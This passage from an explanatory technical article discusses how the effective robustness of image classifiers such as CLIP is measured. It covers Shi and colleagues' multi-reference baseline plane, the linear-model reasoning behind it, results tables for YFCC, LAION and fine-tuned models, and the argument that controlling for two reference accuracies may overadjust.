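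When OpenAI fitted CLIP's new classifier on ImageNet, accuracy rose significantly on ImageNet-V2 but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. The adapted model is probably the better choice for ordinary photographs, and the zero-shot model for drawings. But the adapted model lost effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 even though its accuracy there rose, so choosing by effective robustness would wrongly rule it out for photographs too.

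The choice of fine-tuning method raises the same issue. Andreassen and colleagues found about the same effective robustness whether they trained a whole network or only its last layer, although training the whole network gave higher final accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning strategies and reports robustness to other domains as an absolute level instead of a distance from a line. Training only a final linear layer gave the lowest robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning gave the highest, 73%. A user would care about that difference even if both models were equally far from the line.

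Comparing how well training methods generalise requires the training-data reading, because a difference in training data can look like a difference in method. The cleanest test uses the same images for every method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* did this with 463,622 ImageNet training pictures whose original Flickr text the team had recovered. CLIP models trained on these pictures and their text roughly followed the line for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so learning from captions gave no visible advantage. However, the best caption format reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, and a difference might be harder to see at such low accuracy. Under both readings, ImageNet is the right reference here because it matches every model's training images. When the training images differ, a fair test of the method also needs to measure how well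 each model learned its own training distribution, which ImageNet accuracy alone cannot do.

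## Controlling for accuracy on two test sets

Shi and colleagues proposed testing every model on one reference test set for each training distribution in the comparison, and predicting its accuracy under distribution shift from all of those scores. They call the resulting measure multi-ID effective robustness. For example, a comparison of ImageNet models with YFCC models uses both an ImageNet test set and a YFCC test set. A YFCC model's low ImageNet score still lowers its predicted accuracy, but its high YFCC score raises it.

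### The baseline plane

With two reference test sets, the baseline function takes two accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

The weights w_x and w_y determine how much each reference accuracy counts, and b is the intercept. On logit scales in three dimensions this function is a flat plane, just as the single-ID baseline is a straight line in two. The multi-ID effective robustness of a model f is its height above or below that plane, converted back into percentage points:

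ρ(f) = (shifted accuracy of f) − β(first reference accuracy of f, second reference accuracy of f)

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Build a labelled reference test set from each of the two training datasets, and keep its images out of the training data.
2. Train many models on each dataset alone and on mixtures of the two.
3. Find the classes that appear in both reference test sets and in the shifted test set, and measure each model's three accuracies on those classes only.
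4. Convert the accuracies to logits and fit w_x, w_y and b by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted shifted logits.
5. Convert each predicted logit back into an accuracy with expit, and subtract it from the model's actual shifted accuracy.

Shi and colleagues judge the fit by R², the share of the variance that the plane explains, and by the mean absolute error, the average size of the prediction errors in percentage points. They suggest that researchers could use the method only when the fit meets a minimum quality. The formula extends to three or more datasets by adding a weight for each, but they did not try this because it would mean training many more models.

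### Models with varied accuracies

Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two reference accuracies. For the ordinary ImageNet classifiers, Shi's team used three sizes of ResNet and three vision transformers. They trained CLIP models with two sizes of ResNet on YFCC-15M and on LAION-15M, a random sample of 15 million pairs from the 400-million-pair version of LAION. They discarded CLIP models that scored below 5% on ImageNet.

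Training on random subsets of 5% to 50% of a dataset mostly moves a model along the line for that dataset. To get models between the lines, the team combined a fraction λ of one dataset with a fraction 1 − λ of the other. They used values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 for ImageNet with YFCC or LAION, and from 0.001 to 0.995 for ImageNet with CIFAR-10. Mixtures made up more than half of the models in both comparisons with web data:

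| Datasets compared | First dataset only | Second dataset only | Mixtures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 21 | 89 | 38 | 148 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | 36 | 13 | 54 | 103 |
| ImageNet and LAION | 37 | 14 | 56 | 107 |

The team also downloaded CLIP models that other groups had trained and fine-tuned some of its own CLIP models on ImageNet. It fitted the plane without these models, then compared them with it.

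### Test sets from unlabelled data

The team built the LAION test set the same way as the YFCC one described earlier, which has 50 images in each of 451 classes. LAION has no user tags, so they searched the whole caption for a single matching class name instead. This gave 20,400 images in 408 classes.

Using only shared classes shrinks these sets further. For example, the ObjectNet comparison with YFCC can use only those of ObjectNet's 113 ImageNet classes that are also among YFCC's 451. "ImageNet accuracy" can therefore refer to different sets of classes in the YFCC and LAION comparisons, so small differences between their results may not mean much.

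Automatic labels can be wrong because text may mention an object that is not in the picture, or use a class name in another sense. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* searched Flickr for ImageNet classes and checked the images by hand. Of the images found, 96% were suitable for "lion", but only 52% for "fig", 41% for "hen" and 38% for "parking meter".

The same researchers also assigned labels by searching image text for class names, and compared them with human labels. The automatic labels were 89% correct for a set of ImageNet pictures but only 48% correct for pictures from OpenImages, another labelled collection. They suggest that matching works well on ImageNet because its labels depended strongly on the text, whereas OpenImages labels were independent of it. YFCC is probably more like OpenImages, since nobody chose its photographs by searching for ImageNet classes.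 However, the researchers usually accepted the first matching class, while Shi and colleagues required that exactly one class match, so the error rates may differ.

The list of names also matters. In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) labelled YFCC images with two lists of names for the same ImageNet classes, accepting only single matches both times. A classifier trained on images selected with the default list reached 12.4% accuracy on ImageNet, and one trained on a slightly smaller set selected with their own list reached 15.1%. These were training sets, but the choice of names could affect a test set in the same way.

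Even with perfect labels, the matched images would not be a random sample of the training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* applied a similar single-match rule to titles and descriptions and labeled only 11.4% of YFCC-15M. Class sizes ranged from one image to 280,351. A test set with 50 images per class is therefore far more balanced than the data the models trained on.

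Label errors that affect all models equally do limited harm. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and no model's answer ever matches a wrong label. A true accuracy of 80% is then measured as 64%, and a true accuracy of 40% as 32%. Every model's score changes by the same rule, so a different weight and intercept can compensate for most of the change.

Errors that favour one group are more serious. The LAION labels come from captions, and the LAION models were trained on similar captions. If these models have learned common mistakes in the captions, their repeated mistakes may be scored as correct. This would raise their LAION accuracy and therefore their predicted shifted accuracy, making them look less robust than they are.

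Better filtering could remove some of the errors. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) describes LAIONet, a set of LAION images also chosen by matching captions to ImageNet classes. LAIONet excludes images whose caption was too dissimilar to the class definition, based on a CLIP comparison of the two texts. This should catch many captions that use a class name in the wrong sense, but it can't catch those that use the name in the right sense when the object isn't in the picture.

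### Why a plane should fit

The linear model of Nguyen and colleagues, used earlier to explain the reversals, also gives a reason to expect a plane. In that model, a classifier's probit accuracy on a test set is the product of k, the test set's signal strength, and the cosine of the angle between the test and training directions.

Let u and v be the directions of the two reference test sets, t the direction of the shifted test set, and m the direction of the training data, all with length 1. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is their dot product, so

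probit(x) = k · s_u · (u · m)

probit(y) = k · s_v · (v · m)

probit(shifted accuracy) = k · s_t · (t · m)

As long as u and v are not parallel, t can be split in exactly one way into a multiple of u, a multiple of v, and a remainder r at right angles to both:

t = g·u + h·v + r

Taking the dot product of each side with m gives

t · m = g(u · m) + h(v · m) + r · m

Now suppose that m lies in the span of u and v, which means that it is a weighted sum of the two. Then r is at right angles to m as well, so the last term is zero. Substituting the first two probit formulas gives

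probit(shifted accuracy) = (g · s_t / s_u) · probit(x) + (h · s_t / s_v) · probit(y)

The factor k cancels, which leaves the two weights the same for every such model. The models therefore all lie on the same plane, regardless of how much data they trained on or which of the two datasets it came from. The intercept is zero because random guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, which is zero on the probit scale.

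The condition on m holds for all models in the fit if each reference test set has the same direction as its training data. Models trained on the first dataset then have m = u, and those trained on the second have m = v. In the linear model, training on a mixture gives a weighted average of u and v, which is also in their span. Real test sets built by matching text will have only roughly the same direction as the training data, so the plane should fit approximately.

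We can apply this correction to the earlier example with two equally good models. The directions of A and B were 60 degrees apart, the shifted test set was midway between them, and k and all the signal strengths were 1. The sum of the two reference directions has length √3, so t = (u + v)/√3 and both weights are 1/√3, or about 0.577. Model A has probit accuracies of 1 and 0.5 on the two reference test sets, so its predicted probit accuracy on the shifted test set is 0.577 × 1.5 = 0.866. This corresponds to an accuracy of 80.7%, which equals its actual accuracy. Model B has the same two reference accuracies in the opposite order, so its predicted accuracy is the same. Both models therefore have an effective robustness of zero, compared with 14 points each when the only reference was the other model's test set.

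A model trained on an equal mixture of A and B points in the direction of the shifted test set. With k still at 1, it has a probit accuracy of 0.866 on each reference test set, and the plane correctly predicts a probit accuracy of 1, or 84.1%, on the shifted one. Shi and colleagues use the logit scale instead of the probit scale, but using the same weights with logits changes the predictions for these three models by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

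Two models with zero effective robustness can still differ in shifted accuracy. When the shifted test set is 20 degrees from test set B and 40 degrees from test set A, the weights are about 0.39 for test set A and 0.74 for test set B. Both models again lie exactly on the plane, although model B scores 82.6% on the shifted images and model A scores 77.8%. The plane accounts for this gap because it gives more weight to test set B, on which model B does better.

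The derivation also indicates that a model could lie above the plane if m is not in the span of u and v, because the term k · s_t · (r · m) then remains. This term is positive when the training data shares something with the shifted images that neither reference test set captures. For example, accuracy on two sets of photographs may not reflect what a model learned from drawings in a third source.

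### Which models set the baseline

Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline only to standard ImageNet models, but models trained on one dataset are not enough to fit a plane. If the accuracies are linearly related, these models all lie on a single line in the three-dimensional plot, and infinitely many planes contain that line. Models trained on a second dataset add a second line, and the two lines together determine the plane.

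With only two lines, a good fit would prove little, because both lines pass through the point for chance accuracy and two lines that cross always share a plane. The models trained on a single dataset would therefore fit well even if one group did far better on the shifted test set. The models trained on mixtures test the fit because they could lie off this plane.

Shi's team checked this by fitting planes without the models trained on mixtures of two datasets, then using the planes to predict those models' accuracy on the shifted test sets. For mixtures of ImageNet and YFCC, the mean absolute error ranged from 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2 to 1.7 on ObjectNet. For ImageNet and LAION, it ranged from 0.5 on ImageNet-V2 to 2.9 on ObjectNet. Including the mixture-trained models in the fit roughly halved both ObjectNet errors and made a smaller difference elsewhere. This is decent evidence that the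 plane holds for models trained on combinations of the two datasets, but it doesn't test models trained on a third dataset.

The team fitted the plane to all the models together so that it would not favour those trained on particular data. It fitted the single-ID baseline the same way, so its single-ID values differ from those in earlier papers. When the line is fitted only to ImageNet models, an ordinary ImageNet classifier has an effective robustness of about zero, and any lead a CLIP model has over it counts in full. When the line is fitted to all the models, the prediction errors must average zero on the logit scale. If one group is above the line, others must be below it, so part of CLIP's lead appears as a negative value for ImageNet models.

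In the LAION comparison, with ImageNet as the only reference, LAION models averaged 9.5 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet models averaged −9.5. In the YFCC comparison, nearly the same number of ImageNet models averaged −2.8 points on the same test set. The ImageNet models' average probably changed mostly because the other models in the fit were different, although the classes also differed. These single-ID values can usefully be compared with multi-ID values from the same set of models, but not with the 29.1 points that Taori and colleagues reported for ImageNet-R.

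Multi-ID values also depend on which models are used to fit the plane. A value of zero means that a model does as well as the plane predicts, not that it is as robust as a standard ImageNet classifier. Adding more models of one kind would pull the plane towards them and could change every other model's value.

When all the models have the same training data, Shi and colleagues recommend the plane, their multi-ID measure, only as a supplement to the line. They compared the two methods' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For ImageNet models on ObjectNet, τ was 0.81, so the rankings largely agreed. For the 14 LAION models, it was 0.65 on ObjectNet but −0.49 on ImageNet-V2, where the two methods tended to put the models in opposite orders.

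### How close the reference test sets should be

Each reference test set is in-distribution for only some of the models. Shi and colleagues assume that the training distributions are closer to each other than to the shifted test sets, so that both reference test sets are fairly close to every model's training data. They argue that the ordinary images in ImageNet, YFCC and LAION are more like each other than like the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

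This seems reasonable for sketches but doubtful for ImageNet-V2, which replicates ImageNet and so is probably closer to ImageNet than YFCC is.

The plane can be derived without this assumption, even for reference test sets 60 degrees apart, but the assumption affects how to interpret the result. If one of the reference test sets consisted of sketches, accuracy on it would predict accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch very well. Controlling for it would then factor out the ability to recognise sketches, which is what a researcher using ImageNet-Sketch wants to measure.

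Reference test sets can also be too similar. If they were almost identical, every model would score about the same on both, and least squares could not reliably divide the weight between them. Small measurement errors could then make one weight much too large and the other much too small. Predictions for models like those in the fit would be barely affected, but predictions for a model with an unusual gap between its two reference scores could be far off. Shi and colleagues did not study how the similarity of the reference test sets affects the results, and they did not resolve how to compare models trained on very different distributions.

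## What the correction does to the advantage of image-text models

By 2022 the leading explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language during training, the wording of prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards a model for matching each image with its own caption and not with others. The researchers concluded that the more diverse training distribution was the main cause and that the other four contributed little or nothing. They measured robustness with ImageNet as the only reference, so the correction by Shi and colleagues bears directly on this conclusion.

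### The case for training data

In the slides *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, Fang, Wortsman and colleagues arrange the main experiments in a two-by-two grid. The training images come from ImageNet or YFCC, and the model learns from them with or without language.

For ImageNet, the team used the captioned Flickr pictures described earlier. A classifier trained on 40% of them reached 33.8% on ImageNet, against 31.5% for the best CLIP model trained from scratch on all of them with their original text. The classifier also scored higher on ImageNet-V2 (27.6% against 24.0%), ImageNet-R (13.0% against 10.9%) and ImageNet-Sketch (4.7% against 2.7%), while CLIP was slightly ahead on ObjectNet (9.1% against 7.9%). Starting CLIP training with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but added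 no effective robustness.

For YFCC, the team needed a model that learned from the images with almost no language. They started with a network trained using SimCLR, which teaches a network to represent two randomly altered copies of a picture alike and other pictures differently. They then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million YFCC pictures whose text named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. No language model was involved. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC captions had similar scores of 37.9% and 19.9%.

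In both comparisons of models trained with and without language, the models use the same collection of images, so a mismatch with ImageNet affects them about equally. But the conclusion about training data depends on comparing YFCC models with ImageNet models, and the mismatch affects only the YFCC models.

Fang and colleagues had noticed a related weakness of the measure when they tested more than a hundred prompt variations. Some prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it much less accurate. Mixing CLIP with a classifier that guesses at random had the same effect. For example, if the ResNet-101 compared with CLIP earlier guessed at random on half the images, its accuracy would fall from 76.2% to about 38.2% on ImageNet and from 64.3% to about 32.2% on ImageNet-V2. The line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 28.6% on ImageNet-V2 for a model that accurate on ImageNet,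 so the ResNet's effective robustness would rise from 0.2 to 3.6 points.

The contrastive loss did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Three image-only contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet, showed little or no effective robustness.

### Results for the models in the fit

Shi and colleagues found that most of the image-text advantage disappeared once they controlled for accuracy on both training distributions. The table gives the average effective robustness, in percentage points, of the 13 YFCC models and 14 LAION models they trained.

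| Shifted test set | YFCC models, ImageNet reference only | YFCC models, both references | LAION models, ImageNet reference only | LAION models, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.69 | −0.16 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.90 | 0.89 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 2.59 | 0.77 | 5.96 | 0.00 |

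These values understate the change, because the ImageNet models' effective robustness was negative under the single-reference line and rose to about zero. The LAION models' average lead over the ImageNet models fell from 11.0 points to zero, and their lead on ImageNet-R fell from 18.9 points to −0.1. The YFCC models' average lead fell from 4.2 points to 0.7.

The plane also predicted shifted accuracy much better than the line did. Across the 107 models in the LAION comparison, adding LAION accuracy to ImageNet accuracy as a predictor raised R² for transformed ImageNet-R accuracy from 0.216 to 0.982 and cut the mean absolute error from 9.23 points to 1.32. On ImageNet-Sketch, R² rose from 0.281 to 0.937. A second predictor can never lower R² on the models used in the fit, so a small rise, such as 0.928 to 0.945 on ImageNet-Sketch in the YFCC comparison, is little evidence that the predictor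 helps. The LAION improvements are far too large to explain that way. On ImageNet-V2, the line already had an R² of at least 0.99 in both comparisons, so the plane could improve little on it.

The same correction removed most of the apparent advantage of ImageNet training in the comparison without captions. On three shifted versions of CIFAR-10, the average effective robustness of ImageNet classifiers fell from 2.58 points with CIFAR-10 as the only reference to 0.04 with both references. The average for CIFAR-10 classifiers rose from −1.43 to −0.76, leaving a gap of 0.8 points. Much of this gap came from CIFAR-10.1, where the ImageNet classifiers' lead shrank from 2.7 points to 1.5.

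### Averages that hide differences

The LAION models averaged zero, but they were 1.10 points below the plane on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.77 points above it on ObjectNet. Neither deviation is large, but they suggest that the plane fits some test sets imperfectly. On ObjectNet, the models trained only on ImageNet were also above the plane, by 1.14 points, while those trained on mixtures of ImageNet and LAION were 1.01 points below it. The YFCC comparison had the same pattern. The true relationship may therefore be slightly curved, which would make the plane underestimate accuracy for models trained on one dataset and overestimate it for those trained on a mixture.

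A group average near zero can also hide large differences between individual models. On ObjectNet, the standard deviation among ImageNet models in the LAION comparison was 4.48 points before the correction and 4.18 after, so controlling for LAION accuracy did almost nothing to explain why some of these models do better on ObjectNet than others. Among LAION models on ImageNet-R, by contrast, the standard deviation fell from 8.84 points to 1.05.

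### Models left out of the fit

As a harder test, Shi's team also evaluated models that it had not used to fit the plane. Some came from OpenCLIP, a public project that trains CLIP models on open data. The OpenCLIP models in the LAION comparison were trained on the 400-million-pair version of LAION, about 27 times as much data as the LAION models in the fit. Others were CLIP and SLIP models trained on YFCC, taken from *SLIP* (Mu, Kirillov and colleagues, 2021). The team also fine-tuned its own CLIP models on ImageNet, in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

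The table compares their average effective robustness under the two methods and then breaks down the corrected values by test set.

| Models | Average, ImageNet reference only | Average, both references | ImageNet-V2, both | ImageNet-R, both | ImageNet-Sketch, both | ObjectNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 | −0.33 | 3.12 | 2.49 | −0.22 |
| CLIP by Mu's team, YFCC | 5.35 | −1.34 | −0.83 | −1.86 | −4.16 | 1.49 |
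| SLIP, YFCC | 10.56 | 3.19 | −0.12 | 5.75 | 2.11 | 5.02 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, YFCC | −0.99 | −0.25 | 0.77 | −1.82 | 3.16 | −3.11 |
| WiSE-FT, YFCC | 3.30 | 1.63 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 4.41 | −0.68 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 | 0.38 | 7.49 | −1.31 | −1.35 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, LAION | −1.29 | 2.01 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 7.50 | −2.26 |
| WiSE-FT, LAION | 8.29 | 4.68 | 0.81 | 7.40 | 10.21 | 0.31 |

The largest change was for the OpenCLIP models trained on LAION. Their effective robustness fell from 39.80 points to 7.49 on ImageNet-R, and from 38.92 to −1.31 on ImageNet-Sketch. The uncorrected values were high partly because the single line fitted these test sets very badly. The remaining 7.49 points on ImageNet-R are still a substantial advantage, which is not apparent from the average of 1.30. This advantage might be a real gain from the much larger training set, or an error from extending the plane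 to models far more accurate than those used to fit it, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

The CLIP models fine-tuned after YFCC pretraining have an average effective robustness of −0.25 points, but the individual values include 3.16 on ImageNet-Sketch and −3.11 on ObjectNet. The average is close to zero even though the plane's predictions were off by about three points in opposite directions on these two datasets.

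On ImageNet-Sketch, the correction moved three groups further from zero. The CLIP models by Mu's team went from 0.58 to −4.16 points, the models fine-tuned after YFCC pretraining from 2.20 to 3.16, and those fine-tuned after LAION pretraining from 3.47 to 7.50. The plane's R² on the models used to fit it does not explain this, because ObjectNet had a lower R² than ImageNet-Sketch in both comparisons, yet the plane's mean error on ObjectNet was no larger than the line's for any of the eight groups. A good fit to one set of models is therefore weak evidence that the plane will work for models trained differently.

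Forgetting may explain the result for the LAION models. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises ImageNet accuracy but can lower accuracy on LAION images, and the plane's predictions for sketches depend heavily on LAION accuracy. If a model loses accuracy on LAION photographs but still recognises drawings, the plane will predict too low a score for it on ImageNet-Sketch.

The correction also weakens the usual conclusion that fine-tuning reduces effective robustness. With ImageNet as the only reference, the average for LAION models appeared to fall sharply, from 5.96 points before fine-tuning to −1.29 after. With both references, it rose from 0.00 to 2.01. For YFCC models, the apparent loss shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0. These comparisons are rough, because the groups before fine-tuning include weaker models trained on subsets of the data. Still, they suggest that much of CLIP's apparent loss of robustness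 in fine-tuning comes from the choice of reference.

### SLIP and WiSE-FT

The highest corrected averages were 3.19 points for SLIP and 4.68 for WiSE-FT after LAION pretraining. Shi and colleagues noted that these gains were not consistently significant across test sets. They drew no firm conclusion about either method because both may change what counts as the model's training distribution.

SLIP adds the SimCLR task to CLIP. At each step, the image encoder receives one crop of a picture to match with its caption and two altered copies to match with each other, and the training loss is the sum of the two tasks' losses. Mu and colleagues found that this raised zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about 5 points, for example from 37.6% to 42.8% for a mid-sized model. Shi is concerned that the altered copies are in effect different training images, so a test set of unaltered YFCC pictures may no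 longer represent what the model trained on.

SLIP's average lead over the CLIP models that the same team trained on YFCC was 5.2 points with ImageNet as the only reference and 4.5 points with both references. The correction removed most of SLIP's advantage over ImageNet models but little of its advantage over CLIP. A mismatch between YFCC and ImageNet cannot explain much of the remaining lead over CLIP, because both groups of models trained on YFCC. The altered copies could explain it, perhaps by exposing the model to more varied colours and compositions. That would still benefit anyone choosing how to train on YFCC, even if researchers disagree about whether to call it robustness.

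Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced WiSE-FT to keep more of CLIP's accuracy on shifted data after fine-tuning. If θ₀ are the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, WiSE-FT uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α is between 0 and 1. Shi's team set it to 0.5, the default that Wortsman's team recommends. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually ruins them, but it works here because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one. The averaged network has no obvious training distribution, however. Wortsman's team avoided the term "in-distribution" altogether because their zero-shot models had not trained on the reference data.

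The linear model behind the plane suggests that this may matter less than it seems. In that model, a classifier's weights point in the direction of its training data. If one classifier's weights point towards LAION and another's towards ImageNet, their weighted average lies in the span of those two directions, as do the weights of a classifier trained on a mixture. The derivation of the plane therefore applies to the averaged classifier too, even without a defined training distribution, and its predicted effective robustness is zero. The 10.21 points on ImageNet-Sketch must then come from something the linear model leaves out. Real networks have many layers and do not average so simply. They may also have learned about drawings from LAION in a way that accuracy on the two reference test sets does not reflect.

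The averaged network stays closer to its pretraining than to its fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) compares how CLIP networks represent images, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of representations match up to rotation and scale. The WiSE-FT network scored 0.83 against the zero-shot network and 0.59 against the fine-tuned one. It kept 43% of the zero-shot network's features, compared with 19% after ordinary fine-tuning. These results are a reason to keep a test set from the pretraining source among the references, but they do not determine how much weight that test set should have.

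WiSE-FT's effect on accuracy is easier to establish because measuring it requires no baseline. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a small CLIP model raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.4% to 74.9% and lowered average shifted accuracy from 57.4% to 56.6%. WiSE-FT reached 70.2% on ImageNet and 58.1% on the shifted test sets, the highest shifted accuracy of the three by a small margin. The benefit seems to depend on how well the zero-shot model handles the data. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports that averaging helped every fine-tuning method it was added to on DomainNet, a collection of photographs and artwork that zero-shot CLIP handles well. Averaging gave no benefit on wildlife photographs, which zero-shot CLIP handles poorly.

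### What changes in the 2022 explanation

Fang and colleagues tried to explain why CLIP has more effective robustness than ImageNet models. Shi's results suggest that models trained on YFCC or on 15 million LAION pairs have little extra robustness to explain. The training distribution still determines where a model lies relative to the ImageNet line, as Fang's team found, but a high position is partly due to a low ImageNet score. That position is therefore not enough evidence that diverse data makes representations more robust.

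Training data still has a large effect on accuracy under shift. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that changing the mix of natural and stylised images in CLIP's training data strongly changed its performance on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch relative to the ImageNet line, but barely changed it on natural photographs. The correction changes only the accuracy that researchers expect from a model's other scores, not the model's actual accuracy on sketches.

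Researchers cannot apply the correction to OpenAI's original CLIP because its training data is private. Given the OpenCLIP results, a suitable reference would likely remove much of CLIP's lead over ImageNet models, but nobody has measured how much.

The correction leaves Fang's finding about language largely unaffected, because that finding came from comparing models trained on the same images. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison in *Data or Language Supervision*, using 10 million images to train CLIP with captions and DINO, an image-only method, without them. They then fitted a linear classifier on each network's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%, so their losses were practically equal, at 12.8 and 12.9 points. However, the comparison did not include sketches or renditions, where CLIP's uncorrected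 advantage is largest. Fitting the classifiers could also have hidden part of a difference, because fitting one on ImageNet lowered the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

Higher accuracy on shifted data alone is not evidence that language improves robustness. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers so that the similarities between their image features matched the similarities between written class descriptions. Accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 10.6% to 15.0%, but accuracy also rose on the training distribution, TinyImageNet, from 58.7% to 65.6%. Without a baseline fitted to comparable models, we cannot tell whether accuracy on ImageNet-R rose more than the gain on TinyImageNet would predict.

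The main evidence against Fang's finding comes from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on matched mixtures of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches. More varied mixtures helped both, but CLIP consistently did better. The researchers suggest this may be because its captions were richer than class labels, since some named the picture's style as well as the object.

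A theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023), supports this explanation. In its model, captions improve robustness only if they mention enough features that are not directly tied to the class. A caption that names only the class works like an ordinary label. This would explain why captions of the form "a photo of a dog" bring no advantage, but it does not easily account for Fang's result. Fang's captions included titles, tags and descriptions and had a median length of 17 words, though much of that text may have had little to do with what the picture showed.

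## Whether two accuracies control for too much

After the average lead of their CLIP models shrank to about zero, Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models "do not have better effective robustness compared to standard image classifiers". But two groups of models can both have zero effective robustness even when one performs much better on the shifted images, so this result doesn't show that training on web data brings no robustness advantage.

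Controlling for two reference accuracies can control for too much because the pair reveals what a model trained on. A model that does much better on ImageNet than on the LAION test set probably trained on ImageNet, and a model with the opposite pattern probably trained on LAION. If LAION models recognise sketches better than ImageNet models do, a regression that puts a large weight on LAION accuracy can include that difference in its prediction, leaving little of it to count as effective robustness. This objection seems to be missing from the published debate, but the linear model of Nguyen and colleagues shows how strong it is.

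### A ten-point difference that scores zero

Training distributions A and B from the earlier example are 60 degrees apart, and k and all the signal strengths equal 1. The shifted test set still lies between them, but it is now 50 degrees from A and 10 degrees from B.

| | Test set A | Test set B | Shifted test set | Prediction from both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 84.1% | 69.1% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
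| Model B | 69.1% | 84.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% |

Each model scores 84.1% on its own test set. On the shifted images, model A loses 10.1 points and model B loses 0.4. Both models lie exactly on the plane, so both have an effective robustness of zero, even though most people would call model B more robust to this shift.

Rearranging the baseline function shows where the difference went. If X and Y are the probit accuracies on test sets A and B, the plane is

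predicted probit accuracy = 0.20 · X + 0.88 · Y = 0.54 · (X + Y) + 0.34 · (Y − X)

The sum X + Y is 1.5 for both models and reflects their general quality. The difference Y − X is −0.5 for model A and 0.5 for model B, so here it reflects only which data each model trained on. The last term therefore adds 0.17 for model B and subtracts 0.17 for model A. A baseline that used only the sum would predict 79.2% for both, giving model A an effective robustness of −5.2 points and model B 4.6 points.

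Training both models on four times as many examples doesn't reveal the difference either. Model A then gets 9.9% of the shifted images wrong and model B only 2.4%, but both still score zero on effective robustness.

In this linear model, moving the shifted test set would not help. On any given test set, the accuracy of a classifier trained on A, B or any mixture of them depends only on the factor k and the direction of its training data between A and B. Two reference accuracies are enough to work out both, so they also determine the accuracy on any shifted test set.

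### The same mistake in epidemiology

Adjusting for a variable can make an estimate worse, a problem epidemiologists call overadjustment bias. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not always towards the null* that this bias commonly arises when researchers want the total effect of a cause but adjust for a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts. If the whole effect passes through the mediator, the adjusted estimate is exactly zero.

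For image models, the cause is the choice of training data, the mediator is what the network learns from that data, and the outcome is accuracy on the shifted test set. Reference accuracy only measures what the network has learned, since scoring well on ImageNet doesn't itself make a model better at sketches. But Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for a consequence of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself. In the linear model, one reference accuracy captures part of what a classifier has learned, and two capture everything it has learned that matters to the outcome.

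The corrected value can be larger than the true difference, so it is not a cautious lower estimate. In a simulation by Smit's team, education lowered the risk of breast cancer by reducing smoking but raised it more in other ways. Overall, education raised the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking increased the estimate to 13 points, because it removed only the protective part. Controlling for a second reference accuracy could likewise exaggerate or reverse a difference between two groups of models if the training data affects shifted accuracy in opposing ways.

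### What would produce a score above zero

The derivation of the plane showed that a model can leave the plane only if the direction of its training data lies outside the span of the two reference directions. For example, suppose that drawings have a feature at right angles to both A and B, and that the direction of the shifted test set lies midway between A and B, tilted 30 degrees towards this feature. Both weights are then 0.5, and models A and B each score 77.3% on the shifted set, as predicted.

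Model C is trained on data that starts in the direction of B and tilts 30 degrees towards the drawing feature. With k equal to 1, it scores 66.7% on test set A and 80.7% on test set B. The plane predicts 74.2% on the shifted set, but model C scores 81.6%, so its effective robustness is 7.4 points.

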